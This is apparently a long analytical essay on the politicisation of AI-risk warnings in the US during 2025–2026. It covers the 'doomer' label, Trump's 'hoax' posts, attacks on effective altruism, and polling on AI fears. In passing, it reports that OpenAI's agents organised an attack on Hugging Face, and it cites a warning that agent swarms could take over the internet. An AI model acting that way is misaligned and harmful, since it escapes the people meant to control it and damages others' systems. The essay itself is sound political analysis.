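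Gary Marcus separated Coxon's credibility from the question of extinction better than most. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but first he defended Coxon against people who were spreading false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus pointed out that Coxon had spent about three years inside the two companies, so he could say what people there were thinking, though some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon's biography is useful evidence of whether his colleagues really believe that AI could kill everyone, but it has almost no bearing on whether they are right.

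## How did the label enter American party politics?

American politicians most eagerly took up the complaint that doomers have rich donors, which they got from venture capitalists. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He divided the people asking for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that favoured Prohibition in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was wicked, and the bootleggers profited from the ban. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a long campaign to demoralise society. The list already put fear of AI next to causes that many conservatives dislike, though neither essay was about Democrats or Republicans.

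In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to quit. The directors said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. But two of them had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that doomers had nearly wrecked a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Effective altruism already had a bad name, because a jury had just convicted its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Few people outside the industry drew any political lesson from the boardroom fight. Much of the public saw it as an internal corporate story, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

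### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in 2025, and he made David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. In August 2025, Sacks wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong."

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, summarized Sacks's reasons. Doomers had expected one AI model to start improving itself and leave every competitor behind, Sacks wrote, but the leading companies kept overtaking one another. He argued that no single company could control the technology, because models that anyone could download offered most of the capability at a fraction of the price. Models also still needed people to prompt them and check their work, and he thought they were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

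OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. Sriram Krishnan, his colleague at the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Obsolete that the two men's posts were "deranged and/or dishonest". Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered more calmly that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence".

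Some doomers had predicted that one developer would take a runaway lead, and Sacks was right that none had. Events undermined his point about human control eleven months later, when OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face. It is also odd to take comfort from competition, because it gives every company a reason to hurry, as Coxon complained when he resigned.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

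In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase modelled on President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex" of generals and arms makers. He said a few billionaires in the effective altruism movement had spent $1 billion turning the public against the technology.

He took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a handful of donors, including Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) collected some replies. A spokesperson for Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, said that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also saw enormous potential in the technology. Matthew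 Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate.

Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that a few donors pay for much of the organised advocacy. Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed what the public thinks. He pointed to a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show what caused the gap. The donors paid for warnings about losing control of AI, so if the money had changed public opinion, Americans should be especially afraid of that. They don't seem to be, because the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below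 job losses and damage to relationships. Adelstein likewise said that most people worry about cheating, bias and work.

The word soon moved into campaign politics. In January 2026, Sacks argued that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). By April, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump were calling the whole AI safety community "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They accused it of holding America back and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to the largest of these groups, Leading the Future. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, launched his own super PAC.

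AI safety groups were also paying to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI, and ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored YouTube videos. By 6 November 2026, super PACs that favour AI safety or draw on popular anger at AI companies had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by super PACs on the technology right, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

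Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this money had polarised her field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

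People more senior than Coxon had said similar things before, to much smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma drew about a million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

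The argument was hardly new, so Lichtenberg looked to the audience to explain the difference. Between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disliked how fast companies were building them, and 77 percent worried about their own electricity bills. People who already resented the industry may have been more ready to believe the worst about it. Lichtenberg also suggested an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether the warning about AI is true.

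Coxon's former colleagues mostly backed him. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk also supported pacing. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology.

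At first, in the second week of September, the political reaction didn't follow party lines. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Earlier that year, Sanders and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had endorsed a joint declaration on AI that called for humans to stay in charge and for companies to be accountable.

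### The "hoax"

That changed on Monday 14 September, when Trump wrote in a string of Truth Social posts that talk of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He complained of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was being interviewed live at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of investors and executives that "the robots will not be taking over".

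Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, pointed out that Trump had grouped AI doomerism with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments as hoaxes. His supporters had heard about those supposed hoaxes for years and knew what to think of the people behind them. Political scientists call this an elite cue, a signal from a party leader that tells followers where their side stands on an issue they may know little about.

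The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the wave of alarm was a "psyop", a military term for psychological manipulation, and connected it to the coming election and to competition from freely available models. On 16 September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

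Meanwhile, a Defense Department account on X had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 17 September, Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* how the administration was casting effective altruists as the villains in a series of memes.

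More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with Trump and told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Others sided with the president, though not always for his reasons. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some dismissed the warnings as a way for big AI companies to make money.

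Conservative writers were quicker to treat the dispute as partisan. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in The New American, Dragu (2026) asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Lowe Doescher (2026) contrasted the president with doomers and with Democrats who had "marched in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies. Readers of that article, which ran in the Washington Examiner twelve days after Coxon's thread, could assume that doomers and Democrats were on the same side.

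### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument was that the rules doomers want would let China overtake the United States. Trump said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI. The argument is serious, and even someone who thinks AI is dangerous could accept it. If America slows down and China doesn't, China may build the most powerful systems first, and everyone will still face whatever danger they bring.

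But this argument applies only to slowing down alone. Altman answered that companies needed the government's help with international coordination, so that nobody would have to slow down alone. Well-informed people disagree about whether China would agree to a deal and keep to it. People who think the danger is a hoax don't have to consider that question, because they see no need for a deal.

Trump also argued that the country already had the only guardrail it needed, "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) added that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. These actions seem to conflict with the claim that the dangers are made up. The two could be consistent if Trump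 meant that AI can do harm in the wrong hands but will never escape human control, though he did not say so explicitly.

The White House also had an economic reason to resist. Building data centres and power stations had become one of Trump's favourite achievements, and share prices slipped on the morning of his posts because investors feared that construction would slow. Basu, a journalist, thought Trump had come to see the boom as his own and the demand for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a guess about his motive, but it would explain why he took the warnings so personally.

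### October to December

On 21 September Trump again insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), and began promoting the name "super intelligence" for the technology. On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use that name in place of "artificial intelligence". On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone still using the old term to be "THE ENEMY", according to Stanciuc's *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). He did not say what would happen to such people, and the order binds only the agencies.

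Trump's new name for the whole technology was a strange choice, because he had called the danger a hoax and the name refers to what doomers fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised "superintelligence" as a word for an intellect that greatly surpasses people in almost every area, and Yudkowsky wants to stop anyone from building one. Trump seems to have meant the name as praise. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, liked it because he thought "artificial" was not very flattering.

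Effective altruists began to respond. On 20 October, the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the movement, replied to the Pentagon's slogan in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He quoted a memo that had circulated in the White House, which accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", a reference to its work on farm animals. He replied that donors had given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it doesn't address the administration's complaint about AI policy. Singer also cited The Economist for the claim that most people who know the movement's principles support it, though people who have learned the principles are probably friendlier to it than average.

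According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), the Democrats won control of Congress in November, and super PACs that favoured faster AI development gained little from their spending. Voters were angry mainly about data centres rather than the risk of human extinction. The attacks on effective altruism continued after the campaign. On 6 December the conservative site Townhall published *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column that tied the movement to both Bankman-Fried and Anthropic.

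### Was the backlash organised?

The most detailed account of September's attacks on AI safety advocates is Johnston's (2026) *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the online publication Model Republic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts spreading hostile claims. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", claims linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacks on METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and arguments that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had long made versions of these arguments, but each became much more common immediately after 8 September.

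Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, the *All-In* podcast and the White House, which had reposted the Pentagon's slogan. Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups did much to spread the story. He also found that some people with no known links to the industry posted heavily, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, as did a few people on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

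Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so the accounts he studied were attacking people like him. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, and says they deserve scepticism too. His stake is a reason to look at how he collected his data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

The way he found the accounts matters most. He searched for particular keywords and picked out accounts that were promoting the hostile story, so every account was included because it attacked AI safety. This is a sensible way to identify the loudest critics, but it can't show how much of the backlash came from them. If 50,000 ordinary users had each complained about doomers once, a study of a few dozen prolific accounts would miss nearly all of them and make the industry's share look far larger than it was.

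Johnston used AI tools to help with the searches, and keywords catch some of the wrong posts. Someone who writes "I'm tired of hearing that we're a doomer cult" is rejecting the phrase, but software that sorts posts by topic may count the post as an attack. Keywords also miss attacks in pictures and podcasts, which is a serious gap because the administration was running a meme campaign and Sacks was making his case on a talk show. People would have to read a random sample of the posts and compare their classifications with the software's to know how much these errors matter.

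The sharp rise after 8 September has an innocent explanation. Coxon's thread was the biggest AI story of the year, and it gave everyone with an opinion about doomers a reason to post that week. Posts agreeing with him must have risen sharply too. It would be a mistake to infer coordination from the timing, because people who react to the same event react at the same time, whether or not anyone has told them to. Sacks made that mistake from the other side when he treated a burst of warnings before an election as a sign of a psyop.

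Payments, instructions, or the same unusual wording from people who claim to be writing independently would be better evidence of coordination. Johnston had come closer to this in January with *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), which described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts all attacked a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Opposing it was strange for people worried about losing to China. Similar wording is harder to explain away than similar timing, although influencers do copy one another without being paid.

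Some of the September backlash was certainly organised, since the administration ran its meme campaign in public. People with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were also among its most vocal participants. Johnston's data support that much, but they don't show that those people directed the rest of the backlash or that it would have been small without them.

### What "EA", "woke" and "hoax" add

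Calling someone a "doomer" accuses them of being too gloomy about the future. In 2025 and 2026, critics paired the label with words that implied the person was also dishonest, unpatriotic and aligned with one party.

Critics who call someone "EA" for warning about AI treat a forecast as a sign of membership in a movement. The connection is real and goes beyond grants, since Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, noted that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. The label lets critics hold the movement's embarrassments, including Bankman-Fried's fraud and its concern for shrimp welfare, against anyone who shares the worry about AI. The Pentagon's slogan went further by setting the movement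 against "Americanism", a word that earlier generations set against communism. This contrast implies that a person who fears AI is loyal to something other than the country.

The word "woke" marks the person as a political opponent. Andreessen's manifesto had already listed existential risk alongside sustainability. Sacks then counted former Biden officials as part of what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump compared the warnings to climate change. A Republican who hears this may conclude that AI safety is another left-wing cause, and that any Republican who believes in it has been fooled. The label fits badly, given what Cruz said and what Bannon and Beck signed. Many people on the left also strongly dislike effective altruism. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the movement had far worse faults than doomerism.

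"Hoax" is the most serious charge, because it accuses the person of lying. It also contradicts "doomer", which implies that the person really believes disaster is coming. Trump came close to noticing this contradiction when he asked on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant that Amodei and Altman were bad businessmen, but they may have called for regulation because they were frightened.

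The charges also call for different defences. Someone accused of gloom can argue about the evidence, and someone accused of being an effective altruist can confirm or deny it. Evidence about AI does little to help someone accused of a hoax, because a hoaxer would present evidence too.

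## What do the public and AI researchers think of the warnings and of those who give them?

Most Americans share the worry that Trump called a hoax. In each of four national polls in September 2026 that asked about AI's dangers or its speed, a majority gave a worried answer. People who share the worry may not like or trust those who give the warnings, and pollsters have rarely asked whether they do.

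### The September polls

Politico published the first of the four on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts. Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, put the share at about two thirds of the roughly 2,000 adults surveyed, counting everyone who saw at least a "moderate" chance. About 17 percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, and 22 percent saw very little or no risk.

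Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about AI's potential effects on science but anxious about jobs. They wanted companies to slow down but not stop.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival one day, including 38 percent who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. Many of the 73 percent may therefore be thinking of people misusing AI, such as terrorists, which is a different fear from Yudkowsky's.

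AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The "too fast" answer doesn't distinguish people who fear for their jobs from people who fear for the species. But about eight in ten of all respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

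Many Americans were already pessimistic about AI before Coxon resigned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65 to 68 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

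Americans have become more negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 39 percent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 36 to 47 percent.

The alarm in September doesn't seem to have changed this general view much. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and the answers barely differed. September's events may still have made people more afraid of extinction, but a question about daily life doesn't measure that.

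### How the wording changes the answer

Landymore's article ran under a headline that most Americans are terrified of AI, while PsyPost reported on research under a headline that most don't fear an AI apocalypse. Respectable surveys can support either headline, because small changes in a question produce large changes in the answers.

The clearest example is a pair of polls on whether AI does more harm or more good. When Quinnipiac asked in September, 53 percent said it would do more harm and 34 percent more good. Gallup also let people say that the two were equal, and 52 percent did, while 39 percent said more harm and 9 percent more good. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about society, but the middle option probably explains most of the gap. A critic and an enthusiast of AI could each quote one of these polls to support opposite claims about whether most Americans think it harmful.

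Questions about extinction differ in how much a person has to believe before saying yes. About 73 percent of people were at least "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, but someone can be that concerned while thinking it very unlikely. Fewer people, about 63 percent, saw a moderate chance or more. Only 27 percent thought extinction was likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Some people may have become more worried between June and September, but these three questions would probably give very different numbers even if nobody had changed their mind.

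The figure is lower again when people are asked how much they worry. Between February and April 2025, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults in its large Pulse survey how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) reported that 37 percent worried "only a little bit" and 19 percent not at all. People in the same survey tended to agree with a statement about the severe dangers of AI, with an average of 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, but agreeing with a statement takes less sustained concern than worrying does.

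Naming a cause of extinction makes people more concerned about extinction. In an earlier poll, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about particular causes, including AI, and several of them worried more people than extinction in general had. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear its end. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general outcome it belongs to. The effect inflates the answers to any question that mentions AI and extinction together, as every poll about the doomers' warning must.

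Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what to do about AI. According to Landymore, 48 percent of Politico's respondents agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Many people who might have accepted a pause presumably chose the slowdown because it was more moderate.

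Support can also depend on which downside a poll question mentions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent backed independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But Goddard reported that Politico's respondents were split over whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind other countries. Advocates of a slowdown and the administration, which warns about China, can therefore each cite a poll that suits them.

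### Why extinction worries people and still ranks low

Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not list it. Among everyone who thought this likely, fewer than one in ten put AI in their top two.

Many of these respondents may not have quite meant what they said. In YouGov's earlier poll, 18 percent said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, but nearly a fifth of Americans probably weren't living as though they had ten years left. Giving an answer about extinction has no consequences for the respondent, and some people probably use it to say that they dislike where things are heading.

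Other people may mean what they say about the danger but see no use in dwelling on it. In an Associated Press interview carried in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Self-driving trucks were a more concrete threat, because he could picture them running up and down Interstate 35 and could vote for someone who promised to protect drivers.

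Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent expected AI to be bad for employment and 69 percent expected it to be bad for privacy. But when pollsters asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

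People rank extinction low mainly when a pollster makes them choose among concerns. When AP-NORC let respondents rate each priority separately, about as many rated human control of AI highly important as did protecting workers. This explains how the Seismic Foundation could find existential risk at the bottom of the public's list while Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about it. These results would not support a claim by Sacks that ordinary people dismiss the danger, or one by safety advocates that voters are demanding action on it above all else.

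The public also doesn't take sides in the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. About half of the Pulse respondents rated several positions on AI. They agreed most with concern about present harms such as biased algorithms and lost privacy (1.4 on the same scale), and nearly as much with the statement about severe danger (1.2). A version that put present harms ahead of speculative ones scored slightly lower (1.0). People who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others, although advocates in the two camps often treat these concerns as competing. The only position respondents rejected on average was that developers should speed up AI to gain its benefits (−0.3).

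### What people think of the people who warn

No published poll seems to ask about "doomers" by name. The closest figure comes from Politico, which found that 26 percent of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, which is also the left's complaint.

The low number doesn't show that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", as Landymore concluded. A person who rejects one cynical explanation may hold another or have no opinion, and someone who believes in the danger may have got the idea elsewhere, such as from a film. Most Americans also distrust the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 27 percent told Gallup that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

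People can believe in a danger and still distrust those who warn about it. An executive who says his own product might kill people is admitting something against his interest, so listeners may believe him while thinking less of him. Their distrust may even make the warning more convincing, since a machine that could end the world is more frightening in the hands of someone they distrust.

The public rates politicians no better. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. So most voters are closer on AI risk to the people who warn about it than to the president who mocks them. But the poll did not ask what voters thought of those who warn, such as Bengio or PauseAI.

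Most Americans would have trouble saying what they think of the people who give these warnings, because they have never heard of them. The Pulse survey measured this for effective altruism, the movement the administration later cast as the villain. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) reported that 12 percent of adults claimed to have heard of it, but 8 percent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Between 1 and 2 percent could explain what effective altruism was on a generous reading of their answers, and about 1 percent could on a strict one.

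The movement's leading figures are just as obscure. William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom each scored 1 or 2 percent, about the same as a fictitious person. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of what Sacks called the Doomer Industrial Complex, scored 4 percent. Sam Bankman-Fried scored 20 percent, slightly higher than Sam Altman at 18 percent.

Among the few who really knew about effective altruism, 65 to 70 percent viewed it favourably and 20 to 28 percent unfavourably. These shares are imprecise because the group included only about 50 to 110 people, or 1 to 2 percent of the 5,600 respondents. People who had heard of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, rated the movement lower, and on the looser test of awareness they made up most of its critics. That doesn't prove that the fraud turned them against it, because, as Jamie E pointed out in a comment, some of them may have heard of effective altruism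 only because of the fraud.

The researchers also read a short description of the movement to people who didn't know it. They described it as using evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and mentioned global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these people, 57 percent responded favourably, 36 percent were neutral and 7 percent disliked the idea. They were less enthusiastic than the insiders, and much less hostile. But the description was positive and dealt more with charity than with AI, so the results reveal little about how people would react to somebody predicting the end of the world.

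Republicans were cooler towards the description than Democrats (50 percent favourable against 67), and their support had fallen more than most groups' since the previous survey, in the summer of 2024. The party difference therefore existed at least eighteen months before the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But the difference was mild, and almost nobody had heard of the idea. Many people must have first heard of the movement from its enemies, through the memes of September 2026. Pulse has no published results from after that campaign, so its figures cover only opinion before the attacks.

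### Did the "hoax" message move Republicans?

If Republicans follow Trump's cues, they should have become less worried about AI after 14 September. Ideally, one pollster would have asked an identically worded question shortly before and after that date and published the answers by party. No published polls seem to meet that standard, so the evidence is indirect.

YouGov has the best long-run series, though it sorts people by ideology instead of party. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end the human race. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. The 17-point gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed. If conservatives had been abandoning the fear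 on Trump's instructions, their number would have dropped.

Most other polls have data from only before or only after Trump's posts. In March, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Early in the summer, YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reported answers on the pace of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, came after the posts, as did YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

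| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 14 September 2026** | | | | |
| YouGov, by March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| **After 14 September 2026** | | | | |
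| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Puts safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap between the parties ranged from 5 to 22 points before Trump's posts and from 7 to 24 points after them. It seems to depend on the question at least as much as on the date. The gap grew nearly fivefold between YouGov's summer and late September results, but it was two thirds smaller in *Trump and AI* than in Annenberg's earlier result, so the apparent trend depends on which results are compared.

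The two questions about pace are the most alike, and they hint at a shift. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too quickly fell from 66 percent in early June to 54 percent in late September. Among Democrats it rose from 71 to 76 percent, while the national total stayed at about 65. This would fit opinion dividing along party lines, and 12 points is probably more than sampling error would produce. But the two polls used different organisations and panels, and offered slightly different answers. YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, as about an eighth of its respondents must have done, while almost none of AP-NORC's did. If the shift is real, it could have happened at any time in the sixteen weeks between the polls.

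Polls from the week of the posts show that most Republicans had barely adopted Trump's view at first. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of how he was handling AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. Nearly three quarters of them chose safety over innovation. Two days is not long for a message to spread, and few people will say they are against safety. But by the end of the month, a majority of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was going too fast.

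The polls are stronger evidence against another of Trump's claims, that Democrats had whipped up the backlash. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centres in polling that week. In Annenberg's surveys, Republican opposition to a new data centre nearby had risen from 39 percent in late winter to 54 percent in the summer, well before Trump blamed the Democrats.

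AI had also been a less partisan subject than most. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. Even after the "hoax" posts, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

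Even a perfect pair of polls from before and after Trump's posts would not isolate their effect, because Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and Altman's support for slowing down all came within a week or so of them. Those events probably raised worry about AI, while Trump probably lowered it. If Republican opinion stayed flat, he might have had no effect, or he might have offset a rise that would otherwise have happened. Such an offset is also one way to read the flat line among conservatives in YouGov's series. Republicans in polls are also self-identified, so if some voters who fear AI stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party would look less worried even if nobody in it had changed their mind.

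Interviewing the same people again avoids that last problem. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 rounds and classified them by the party they had named in an earlier survey. A third round with the same people would be the best available check on whether Republicans changed their views, although it couldn't separate Trump's influence from that of everything else that happened in September.

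### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers don't confirm the claim, sometimes made in the press, that most experts see no scientific support for the danger. They also don't show that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

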